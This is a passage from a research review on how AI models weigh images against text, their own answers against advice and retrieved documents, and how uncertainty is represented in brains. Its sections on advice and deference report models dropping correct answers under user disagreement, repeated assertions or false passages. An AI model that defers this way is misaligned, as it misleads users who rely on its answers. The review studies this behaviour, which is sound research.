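BayesBench also includes the Bayesian Consistency Score, which measures whether behaviour changes in the right direction when conditions change. The score treats each answer as a weighted average of the stimulus and a prior expectation, such as the middle of the range the model has seen so far. An ideal observer relies more on the prior when the stimulus gets less reliable or when the observer learns more about the usual range.

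Ma and colleagues used five manipulations that should each increase the weight of the prior. Two blurred the images, one gave the model a longer history of trials, and two changed the instructions. For each manipulation, a model gains a point if the fitted weight of the prior rises or stays the same, and loses a point if the weight falls. It gets zero points if the weight exceeds 0.9, because the model is then nearly ignoring the stimulus. The total score over three tasks can range from −15 to 15.

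A model whose prior weight did not change in any condition would get full marks, because the scoring rule counts an unchanged weight as consistent. The rule also favours accurate models for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. The prior weight cannot go below zero, so a model that barely relies on the prior to begin with has hardly any room to lose points. The score also ignores the size of the changes. Ma and colleagues chose this because an accurate model needs a smaller adjustment than a poor one, but it means that a chance fluctuation can earn as much as a large, systematic shift.

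One of the changed instructions tells the model that the data are noisy and that it "should behave like a Bayesian observer". A model that then relies more on the prior may just be following the prompt. The other instruction gives the range of the last ten values. When Ma and colleagues gave a deliberately wrong range, the models' errors generally increased, so the models' answers shift toward numbers in the prompt whether or not those numbers are right.

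The scores for blur also don't measure how models weight text against images, because Ma and colleagues fitted them to trials with images alone. They had a good reason, since in trials with both inputs a model could respond to blur by relying more on the text instead of the prior. But with this method, a model can score well and still weight cues poorly. GPT-5 Mini has the highest total of the nine models, 11.9 out of 15, although it most clearly failed to discount a poor image. Llama-4 Maverick comes next with 10.9. Scores also vary a lot between similar tasks. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B got the full 5 points for marker positions and −2 for line ratios.

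### Conflicts between text and images

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, studied what models do when an image and a text disagree outright. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report the content of either the picture or the caption. The models often favoured one of the two regardless of which they were asked about, and which one they favoured varied by model. This preference could be a fixed bias, or it could arise because the model is more uncertain about one input than about the other. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the model's uncertainty about each input alone, as several later studies do.

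Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, used the entropy of the answer token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. They asked six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families about things like the colour of a square. They made the image harder by shrinking or hiding the square and adding other shapes, and made the text harder by replacing "blue" with a clue such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured the entropy with text alone, H_t, and with the image alone, H_v, and compared them with

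ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If H_t is 0.5 and H_v is 1.5, ΔH is −1 and the model is surer of the text. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. Zhang and colleagues call the ΔH at which a model follows the text half the time its balance point, and use it to measure the model's built-in preference. Balance points differed between models. The Qwen models had negative ones, so they had to be clearly surer of the text to follow it even half the time. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text.

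The design is limited because a square is either red or blue, so a model cannot answer with a compromise between the text and the image. A model that follows the text on 70% of trials might be weighing both inputs each time or switching between them.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, examined the probabilities that models assigned to different answers. They gave four small open-weight models 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers. For each question, they calculated the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of the passage's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer, adjusted for answer length. A positive value means the model favoured the passage's answer. They calculated the log-odds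 when the model saw only the question, the question with either the passage or the image, and the question with both.

For an ideal observer with independent cues, log-odds simply add up. The evidence from the text, e_T, is the amount by which the text moves the log-odds from their starting value π₀, and likewise for the image. With both inputs, the log-odds should be π₀ + e_T + e_V. A blurred image needs no smaller weight in this sum, because it already supplies weaker evidence. Barua and colleagues allowed for bias by adding two fixed weights:

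s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

They degraded the images with six levels of blur and the passages by replacing words at random, up to all of them. For each model and set of questions, they fitted the two weights using cases where at most one input was degraded, then predicted the log-odds for new questions with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3. A rule that followed whichever input the model was surer of accounted for 22 to 35 percentage points less, which is good evidence that the models don't just switch to the surer input. For new kinds of damage, blacked-out pixels and vaguer passages, the original weights worked almost as well as weights fitted to that damage.

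Adding a term that let the text and image evidence interact improved the fit by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Although text and image share one network, these models' preferences look much as they would if each input contributed separately. This makes the comparison with sight and touch more reasonable than it would seem from the shared network alone, but it does not show that the models' errors on the two inputs are independent.

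The fitted weights in the main analysis were also all below 1, so the models responded less strongly to the cues than an ideal observer would if the cues were independent. This could be an error or a reasonable discount for correlated cues. Measurement noise may explain some of the shortfall, since the weights were closer to 1 when Barua and colleagues fitted average log-odds instead of individual ones. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 56% to 68% as much weight as images, and this bias appeared in both analyses.

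A model can follow the text even when it gives the text less weight than the image. For Qwen3.5 on the street scenes, the text evidence averaged 4.77 and had a weight of 0.48, while the image evidence averaged −1.65 and had a weight of 0.71. The text therefore contributes about 2.3 and the image about −1.2. Adding the starting preference of −0.1 gives a total of about 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% probability of the text's answer. Barua and colleagues use this to explain what Deng and colleagues had called "blind faith in text". The text in such tests is often the stronger evidence because it states the answer outright, while the model has to work out what the image shows.

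*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) follows Ernst and Banks's procedure most closely. Six open-weight models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob, at one of six levels of blur and pixel noise. A sentence gave its position at one of six levels of precision, from exact to a range half the length of the line. Because the temperature was zero, Xie and Alanwar measured reliability from the models' errors over 200 different stimuli at each level. They then presented both cues together, with conflicts of 0.05 or 0.10, and compared the weight the models gave the image with the ideal weight in each of the 36 combinations of levels.

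The researchers calculated the ideal weight in two ways. One treats the sentence as a Gaussian cue. The other treats every position inside the sentence's range as equally likely and every position outside it as impossible. A slope of 1 means the model's weight for the image rises as fast as the ideal weight.

| Model | Slope, Gaussian ideal | Slope, literal range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
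| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models changed their weights in the right direction, but most changed them too little. The result does not depend on an instruction to combine the sources, because removing that instruction raised the slope against the literal range in four of the five models tested.

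The individual answers are weaker evidence of cue combination than the slopes. Between 39% and 78% of them were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A weight of 0.3 for the image often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest, which is the switching strategy that loses precision. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence against switching from Barua and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A model's probabilities can reflect both inputs even if its printed answer follows only one, especially at a temperature of zero, where the model always prints the most probable answer.

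When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler from the image, the models' readings got much worse. Five of the models gave the image an average weight between 0 and 0.07, while the ideal weight was between 0.02 and 0.20. Ignoring the image would have done little harm, because even at a weight of 0.2, as for touch in the box example, an independent second cue lowers the SD by only about 11%.

A single word can also act as a cue. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple, and asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. The models named the colour in the picture on 64% to 79% of the unfaded images. Naming the object in the question lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, and in five of the six models the relative effect grew as the colour faded. Xie and Alanwar could not compare this effect with an ideal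 observer because their Bayesian prediction was off by up to 0.32 even for objects with no usual colour, where naming the object should make no difference.

Xie and Alanwar's experiments with robots show how a model may come to ignore a cue completely. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, which controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one set of training tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another set, the arrangement of objects revealed the task. When the instruction was changed, the robot followed the new one 97% of the time in the first set and at most 1% of the time in the second. Ignoring the instruction did not hurt performance when training on the second set, because the layout already contained the same information. Where the layout revealed the task, a second system, π₀.₅, followed the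 new instruction in 28% of trials, did the original task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. The weight these systems give a cue therefore depends on how they were trained as well as on how reliable the cue is now.

### Predicting the weights from stated error ranges

These studies base their predictions on the spread of a model's answers, its actual errors or its token probabilities, rather than its stated confidence. The experimenters, not the model, supplied the ranges in Xie and Alanwar's sentences. A model could therefore weight text and images perfectly even if the uncertainty it reports is unrelated to those weights.

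In the missing condition, researchers would show the model the image alone and ask for an estimate and a 95% error range, then do the same with the text alone in a separate conversation. In a third conversation, they would give the model both cues without asking about uncertainty, and check whether the two stated ranges predict its answer.

Suppose the model estimates a value as 0.40 from the image and 0.50 from the text, with stated SDs of 0.10 and 0.20. If the errors are independent, the image should get a weight of 0.8, and the combined answer should be 0.42. But if the model's actual errors are twice as large for images as for text, weights based on those errors would give 0.48. An answer near 0.42 would suggest that the stated SDs, or whatever produces them, determine the weights, while an answer near 0.48 would mean that the model weights the cues by something more accurate than what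 it reports. The two predictions would be the same if the stated SDs matched the actual errors, so the test needs cases where the model misjudges its error on one cue more than on the other.

Models misjudge their error ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics, such as disease prevalence, and gave 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian with mean zero, intervals with 44% coverage would be about 3.4 times too narrow, and those with 9% coverage about 17 times too narrow.

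Overconfidence of this kind does not invalidate the test, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the two ranges. If a model makes every range five times too narrow, the predicted weights stay the same. The test depends on whether the range widens as the cue gets worse, and by how much for images compared with text.

Token probabilities could provide an alternative to the model's stated ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers a numerical question with a whole number. The researcher turns the probabilities of the most likely first tokens into a distribution, then takes the smallest set of numbers that reaches the target probability. With marker positions on a scale from 0 to 99, an experimenter could do this for each cue alone and test whether these ranges or the stated ones better predict the combined answer.

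A few precautions follow from the earlier results. The text should be vague and give no numerical range, because a model could repeat that range and report it as its own. The final prompt must leave out the model's stated ranges, or the model could use them to calculate a weighted average. The experimenter also needs to know the correlation between the errors on the two cues, because if it is high enough, the model should ignore one cue. The experimenter also needs the spread of the combined answers to check that the model is not copying the text on some trials and reading the image on others.

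## How models weigh their own answer against advice and documents

Cue combination can also be tested with text alone. A model answers a question, then reads an adviser's opinion, or a document that gives a different answer. Its first answer and the new text are two pieces of evidence. If the model weighs them by confidence, it should be less likely to change its first answer when it is more confident in it.

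### How far a disagreement should move a model

Take a question with two options, one of them correct. The model picks A with confidence c, so it puts the odds of A at c/(1 − c). An adviser who is right with probability a then picks B. If A is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − a. If B is correct, the adviser is right, which has probability a. As long as the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

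new odds of A = c/(1 − c) × (1 − a)/a

When the adviser is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, so a disagreement divides the model's odds by 4. If the model is 70% sure of A, its odds fall from 7:3 to 7:12, or about 37%, and it should switch to B. If it is 90% sure, its odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or about 69%, and it should keep A. The new odds are 1:1 when c = a, so the model should switch if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy and keep its answer if it is above.

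Agreement from the same adviser multiplies the odds by 4, which raises 70% confidence to about 90% and 90% to about 97%. A model that starts at 70% should ideally rise 20 points after agreement and fall 33 after disagreement. A model can therefore be right to react more strongly to disagreement than to agreement, so an experimenter has to compare both reactions with the ideal ones.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

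Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...*, ran an experiment that closely matches this calculation. (Kumaran also led the 2026 experiments on declining questions.) They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each question gave two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt described another language model, gave its accuracy on such questions, from 50% to 100%, and either reported its answer or left it blank. This prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The experimenters invented the other model, so they could pair any answer with any accuracy.

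The researchers computed Gemma's confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match accuracy, instead of asking Gemma to state it. The confidence therefore did not appear in the conversation, and when they hid the first answer, Gemma had no record of that answer. The same test is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

When the first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time. The reported averages imply that Gemma also changed about 12% of its hidden answers when the advice was blank, so some of those answers would have changed anyway. With blank advice, it changed low-confidence answers more often, because a low token probability means that the model is more likely to produce the other option when asked again. A correlation between confidence and switching is therefore weak evidence that the model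 uses its confidence.

The confidence level at which Gemma switched answers is better evidence. Gemma nearly always followed opposing advice when its confidence was below a certain level, and mostly kept its answer when its confidence was higher. The level at which it switched half the time rose with the adviser's stated accuracy, which would not happen if its answers were simply unstable.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
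|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma's choices depended on both its confidence and the adviser's accuracy, but it gave the advice far too much weight. On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time should not affect the choice. Gemma treated such advice as if it were right 77% of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared each change in Gemma's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. With the first answer hidden, the changes were on average 2.58 times the ideal size after opposing advice and 1.095 times after supporting advice. At 2.58 times the ideal size, the 21-point fall in the 90% example would be about 54 points, and the model would switch when it should stay. The switching points are safer evidence that the model overreacts to opposing advice, because the 2.58 figure is an average of ratios from single trials,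 and a ratio can become very large when the ideal change is close to zero.

Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect, and opposing advice then changed only 39.2% of answers. When the advice was blank, seeing the answer left Gemma's confidence 21 points above the ideal on average. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice left it 30 points below. With a visible answer and opposing advice, the two errors largely cancelled and confidence was about 9 points too high. Chats usually resemble this last condition, because the model can see what it said before. A researcher who tested only this condition could mistake two large errors for nearly ideal updating.

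Three further experiments looked for the cause of this attachment to a visible answer:

- Gemma might simply copy what it sees. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real, correct answer.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the same place. Gemma still changed visible answers less often than hidden ones, 17.2% against 33.2%.
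- Gemma might favour any earlier answer. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

The last result suggests that the bias depends on whose answer it is. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Experimenters measuring how models use confidence should therefore hide the first answer or present it as someone else's.

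A model can persist in a wrong answer even when its first answer is hidden. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Starting a new chat, which removes the first answer from view, corrected none of them. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

Like Gemma with its answer visible, people tend to stick too closely to their first estimates after receiving advice, according to research summarised in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). GPT-4o showed both of Gemma's biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but its token probabilities were unavailable, and a 7B DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These models are all much less capable than those of late 2026, so the sizes of the effects may be different in current systems.

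### Documents that contradict stored knowledge

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and put them in the prompt. A retrieved document serves as advice, but it usually comes without a stated accuracy.

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31% of the time. Models followed the document less often when they were more confident, as measured by the average token probability of the answer they gave without the document. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

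Even the steepest of these slopes is much shallower than the abrupt switch in the latitude experiment. This doesn't prove that the models underused their confidence. An ideal observer would also trust some documents more than others, so it would switch at different points for different documents, and averaging over those points would give a shallow slope.

The researchers also tested a correction applied outside the model. They ranked the token probability of GPT-4o's answer without the document against those of its other answers without documents, did the same for its answer with the document, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. On cases where either GPT-4o's own answer or the document was right, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Restoring GPT-4o's own answers at random, often enough to cause the same number of stubborn errors, gave only 57.5%. The token probabilities therefore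 contained useful information that GPT-4o had not fully used.

How much a model should trust a document also depends on how often documents are wrong. ClashEval includes three to ten altered versions of each original document, so nearly nine in ten of its question–document pairs contain an altered answer. Wu and colleagues warn that its results do not show how often models make these errors in ordinary use. If 95% of the documents in real use are correct, then under the two-option rule a model should follow a document unless it is more than 95% sure of its own answer. The system proposed in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) lets users state how often they expect documents to be wrong and adjusts its choices to match.

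In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true, without any evidence, and called a model confident only if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed the models misleading evidence. The table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that each model kept.

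| Model | Kept when confident | Kept when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 61% |

Four models clearly kept a larger share of their confident verdicts than of their unsure ones. Phi-4 showed almost no difference, and the other two kept a larger share of their unsure verdicts. Correct but unsure verdicts made up only about 3% of the claims for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, so those rates are less certain. The method also groups everything from slightly sure to certain together, since most of the models repeated the same verdict on more than 80% of claims. Given accurate evidence, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67% of its unsure errors but only 41% of its confident ones.

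*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models but did not measure their confidence. As a proxy for certainty, it used a fact's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, assuming that models have seen popular facts more often. When a prompt opened with a single false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Popularity made little difference for most models in this test, but rates so close to 100% left little room for any effect.

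When the models first gave their own answer and then saw the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models in the study now resisted the false sentence more on popular facts. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of following it fell from 84.6% on the most obscure third of the facts to 53.8% on the best-known third. The second condition changed two things, because the prompt both showed the model's first answer and included a statement that a new source disagreed. The results therefore don't establish that answering first makes a model draw on its certainty. Testing a version with the answer hidden would show which change mattered.

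### Stated confidence and changes of mind

None of the experiments described so far asked the model how sure it was. This matters because stated confidence and token probabilities predict different things, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer while a persuader argued against them over several rounds. Models were more likely to give in when their initial rating was lower, as one would expect if they used their stated confidence.

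Having to state their confidence also made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. It is safer to ask for the confidence figure in a separate conversation, before the model sees any advice. Asking for the model's own view while the document is visible does not solve the problem, because the document may have influenced the reply. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method.

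Stated confidence also changes much less than answers do. In the persuasion experiments on spatial and physical reasoning in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models often abandoned correct answers after several identical assertions, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.982 before the assertions and 0.978 after them.

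By the odds rule, a model should go from 98% sure of one option to 98% sure of the other only if the adviser is right about 99.96% of the time. Repeated assertion is much less reliable than that. The averages combine changed and unchanged answers, so they cannot show how confidence moved on the changed ones alone. Still, a confidence figure that stays flat gives users no warning that the model has changed its answer.

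Different measures of a model's confidence can move in opposite directions. In Tran's dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising. A measure based on the token probabilities of the whole answer often rose on the same turns, and P(true) barely changed unless the user supplied a wrong answer.

Token probabilities also need care when compared over time, because they depend on the text before an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed this by holding answers fixed and changing how confidence in them was measured. The latitude experiment included a check for this effect, with the answer hidden and the advice blank. Gemma's confidence stayed within 0.001 of the ideal on average, so the second prompt alone did not distort it.

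### Deference to users

A model may abandon its answer because a user disagrees, however confident it is. Experimenters can test for this by keeping the claim the same and changing who makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did so in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which shows some deference to users. But they followed credible sources, such as an expert or a textbook, even more often, and they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

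In a second control, the models were told either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that the models were not agreeing just to please the user.

Shapira and colleagues did not measure confidence, and they note that it could explain differences between models. In a larger set that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. For sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, or it may be less willing to revise any answer. Comparing the two models on questions where they are equally confident would help distinguish these explanations.

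Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, applied the same kind of control to stated probabilities. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last figure from the others. If a model gives the outcome a 60% chance and rates the evidence twice as likely if the outcome occurs as if it doesn't, the odds go from 1.5 to 3 and its final figure should be 75%.

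The researchers then added an opinion, attributed either to a third party or to the user. They measured deference as the extra shift in a model's stated figures when the opinion was attributed to the user, and found it across models. Deference generally made the figures less consistent with Bayes' rule in models that already updated too much, but could make them more consistent in models that updated too little. The test compares stated figures only with other stated figures, so a model could pass it even if those figures had no effect on the answers it chose.

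### Preference for text in the prompt

A model can also follow a document because it prioritizes whatever is in the prompt. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models keep using a passage even when told to rely on their own knowledge. Instructions can greatly strengthen this preference. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) kept the question and the false passage fixed and changed only the instruction. One prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, while the other told them to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain. On events from before its training cutoff, o4-mini adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time under the first prompt and 87.0% under the second.

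The model's stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so a difference in initial confidence cannot explain the increase. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost because of the checking prompt, depending on the model.

An experiment on confidence should use the same neutral instruction for every question and compare questions on which the model is more or less sure. If the model follows equally plausible passages at the same rate at every level of confidence, it shows a preference for text in the prompt. Lai and Huang sorted questions by whether the model could answer them correctly without a passage, and did not measure degrees of confidence.

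### Several advisers and shared training

A model with several advisers might just follow the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave each model seven peers and varied how many of them supported the correct answer. Medium-sized models conformed to the wrong answer 10.4% of the time when no peers supported the correct one and 11.5% when two did, but only 2.9% when four did, a majority.

If peers are independent and equally accurate, opposing votes cancel one for one under Bayes' rule, so a model with no view of its own should follow the majority. A model that already has an answer should require a larger majority to switch the more confident it is. On a two-option question with peers who are each right 60% of the time, each disagreeing peer beyond the number who agree divides the odds that the model is right by 1.5. A model that is 70% sure should therefore switch when disagreeing peers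 outnumber agreeing ones by three, and one that is 90% sure should switch only when the margin reaches six. A model that only counts votes would switch at the same margin in both cases. There is some evidence that confidence matters in practice, since *CONCAT* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which models with confident first answers tended to resist conforming.

All these calculations assume independent errors. Two language models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, much as a single model's errors on text and images may be correlated. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset, but their ideal-observer model did not account for this.

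Suppose the model is right with probability c, the adviser with probability a, and both are right with probability b. If they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is

(c − b) / (c + a − 2b)

With c = 0.9, a = 0.8 and independent errors, b is 0.72 and confidence should fall to 69%, as found earlier. If the errors overlap so that b is 0.78, confidence should fall only to 86%. The switching point stays at c = a in both cases, because b is subtracted from both c and a. Agreement should also raise confidence less when errors overlap, so Gemma's response to supporting advice may have been further above the ideal than the ratio of 1.095 suggests.

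Shared training could still justify some of Gemma's extra switching. An adviser who is right 70% of the time overall may do much better on the questions that Gemma finds easy, and a higher switching point would be correct for those questions. But Gemma's 77% switching point with the 50% adviser still looks like a mistake, because that adviser could beat chance on easy questions only by doing worse than chance on others. To control for shared training, an experimenter could use a real adviser's recorded answers, calculate their accuracy separately at each level of the model's confidence, and state that accuracy in the prompt.

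## Whether a signal tracks uncertainty or only its causes

A model that keeps its confident answers and gives up its unsure ones is responding to something that varies with its confidence, which could be a feature of the question. Research on animals faces the same problem. Suppose an animal crosses a road freely by day but lets more cars pass before it crosses at night. It may be less sure of the cars' speed in the dark and leave a larger margin for error. Or it may have learned to wait longer in the dark, without estimating how wrong it could be. We can't tell which from its behaviour on dark nights. Lippl and colleagues call this problem representational indeterminacy. It differs from model indeterminacy, the problem that almost any behaviour fits some probabilistic model.

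Brain recordings alone can't settle whether neurons represent uncertainty or only its causes. If some neurons carry an estimate of how dark it is, a researcher who knows how darkness affects vision can calculate the animal's uncertainty from their activity, even if the neurons represent only darkness and a later stage of the brain works out the uncertainty. In 2020, Edgar Walker's group tried to address this by analysing trials on which an image's contrast stayed the same. Activity in the monkeys' visual cortex still carried information about how uncertain the animals seemed to be. Lippl and colleagues reply that a monkey's estimate of the contrast can vary from trial to trial even when the contrast does not, so the neurons could have been carrying that estimate.

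### Equal uncertainty from different sources

Their remedy is to make an observer equally uncertain in several different ways and check whether the signal takes the same value each time. Suppose an observer judges a car's speed with an SD of 5 km/h (a variance of 25) on a clear day. Darkness and rain each add independent noise, so the variances sum.

| Condition | Variance from darkness | Variance from rain | Total variance | SD |
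|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 km/h |
| Dry night | 75 | 0 | 100 | 10 km/h |
| Heavy rain by day | 0 | 75 | 100 | 10 km/h |
| Moderate rain at dusk | 37.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 10 km/h |

A signal of uncertainty about speed has the same value in the last three rows. A signal of darkness is strong on the dry night, weaker at dusk and absent in daytime rain, so an animal that relied on it would cross too readily in the rain. An animal could instead learn separate rules for darkness and rain, but it would then have to learn how to respond to each combination of the two, again for every new task, which a single signal of uncertainty would make unnecessary.

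A signal could pass this test by tracking a general effect of uncertainty, such as higher arousal, that may occur whatever the animal is unsure about. An arousal signal would respond equally to darkness and rain. Lippl and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call feature specificity, which means that the signal must track uncertainty about one particular feature, such as a car's speed, separately from uncertainty about others, such as its distance. To test whether neurons represent uncertainty about a pattern's orientation, an experimenter can make the pattern's colour or shape harder to judge and check that the signal stays the same.

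Real signals are unlikely to pass or fail outright. A group of neurons might carry good information about uncertainty along with some information about whether darkness or fog caused it. Lippl and colleagues suggest training a decoder on one source of uncertainty and testing it on another. For example, a decoder could learn to predict an animal's error rate from its brain activity as contrast varies, then be tested on darkness. It should make similar predictions for equally uncertain stimuli if the neurons represent uncertainty, or for stimuli of equal contrast if they represent contrast. No fixed number of sources is enough, but each one strengthens the evidence, especially if the sources have little else in common.

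The decoder should also be simple. Retinal activity contains all the information needed to tell a face from a house, but extracting it takes something as elaborate as the rest of the visual system. Similarly, neurons that separately register darkness, rain and distance contain all the information needed to calculate uncertainty. The case that neurons represent uncertainty is stronger when a linear decoder, which only takes a weighted sum of their activity, can read out uncertainty more easily than its causes.

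### Four criteria for a representation

Source invariance fits into a wider set of criteria in a review of research on uncertainty in the brain, *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* by Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023):

- Sensitivity: the signal changes when uncertainty changes.
- Specificity: the signal still changes with uncertainty when a related feature, such as contrast, stays fixed.
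- Invariance: the signal stays the same when such a feature changes but uncertainty does not.
- Functionality: the signal causes behaviour, such as a report of confidence or a decision that takes uncertainty into account.

Specificity here differs from the feature specificity of Lippl and colleagues, which in these terms is invariance to uncertainty about other features. Walker and colleagues found that few studies test all of these properties. Studies that start from a theory of how neurons encode a stimulus often test functionality but rarely invariance, while studies that search the brain for activity correlated with uncertainty test invariance more often. In one study of the second kind, by Michael and colleagues, people sorted objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others, and the same brain signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature mattered on that trial. This rules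 out a signal of general unease, but the signal seems to concern the person's current decision rather than a fixed feature.

Members of the same group revised the criteria in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Specificity now means the share of a signal's variation that the feature of interest explains, so a very noisy neuron has low specificity even if it responds only to uncertainty. The old test, which holds a related feature fixed, is now called "conditional" sensitivity or specificity. The revised criteria also require functionality to be causal. A correlation between a signal and behaviour is only suggestive, and strong evidence requires an experimenter to change the signal and observe a change in the animal's behaviour.

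The revised framework gives a formula for each criterion except functionality. Let s be the level of uncertainty, n its source and r the signal. H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

where the vertical bar means "given that s is known". Take a neuron that fires only in deep darkness. In an experiment with equal numbers of trials in slight and deep darkness, its firing reveals the level of uncertainty perfectly, and its sensitivity is 1. Now add equal numbers of trials in thin and dense fog, where the neuron never fires. Sensitivity drops to 0.31. Invariance is 0, because once the level of uncertainty is known, the source explains all the remaining variation in firing. The neuron has not changed, but the first experiment left out the feature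 that would have exposed it. Pohl and colleagues warn about this problem in general: every measure depends on which features the researcher includes.

They also warn against concluding too much from a failed test across senses. The brain might represent the same quantity separately for sight and for hearing, in which case neither signal would be invariant, but both could still represent that quantity. A language model with different signals for doubtful text and doubtful images could be interpreted the same way.

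### Evidence from neurons

Lippl and colleagues cite one experiment that demonstrated source invariance in visual cortex. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from anaesthetised macaques shown drifting patterns, each a mix of stripes at several orientations. The experimenters made the overall orientation harder to determine in two ways, by widening the spread of orientations (five levels) and by cutting the contrast from 100% to 33%.

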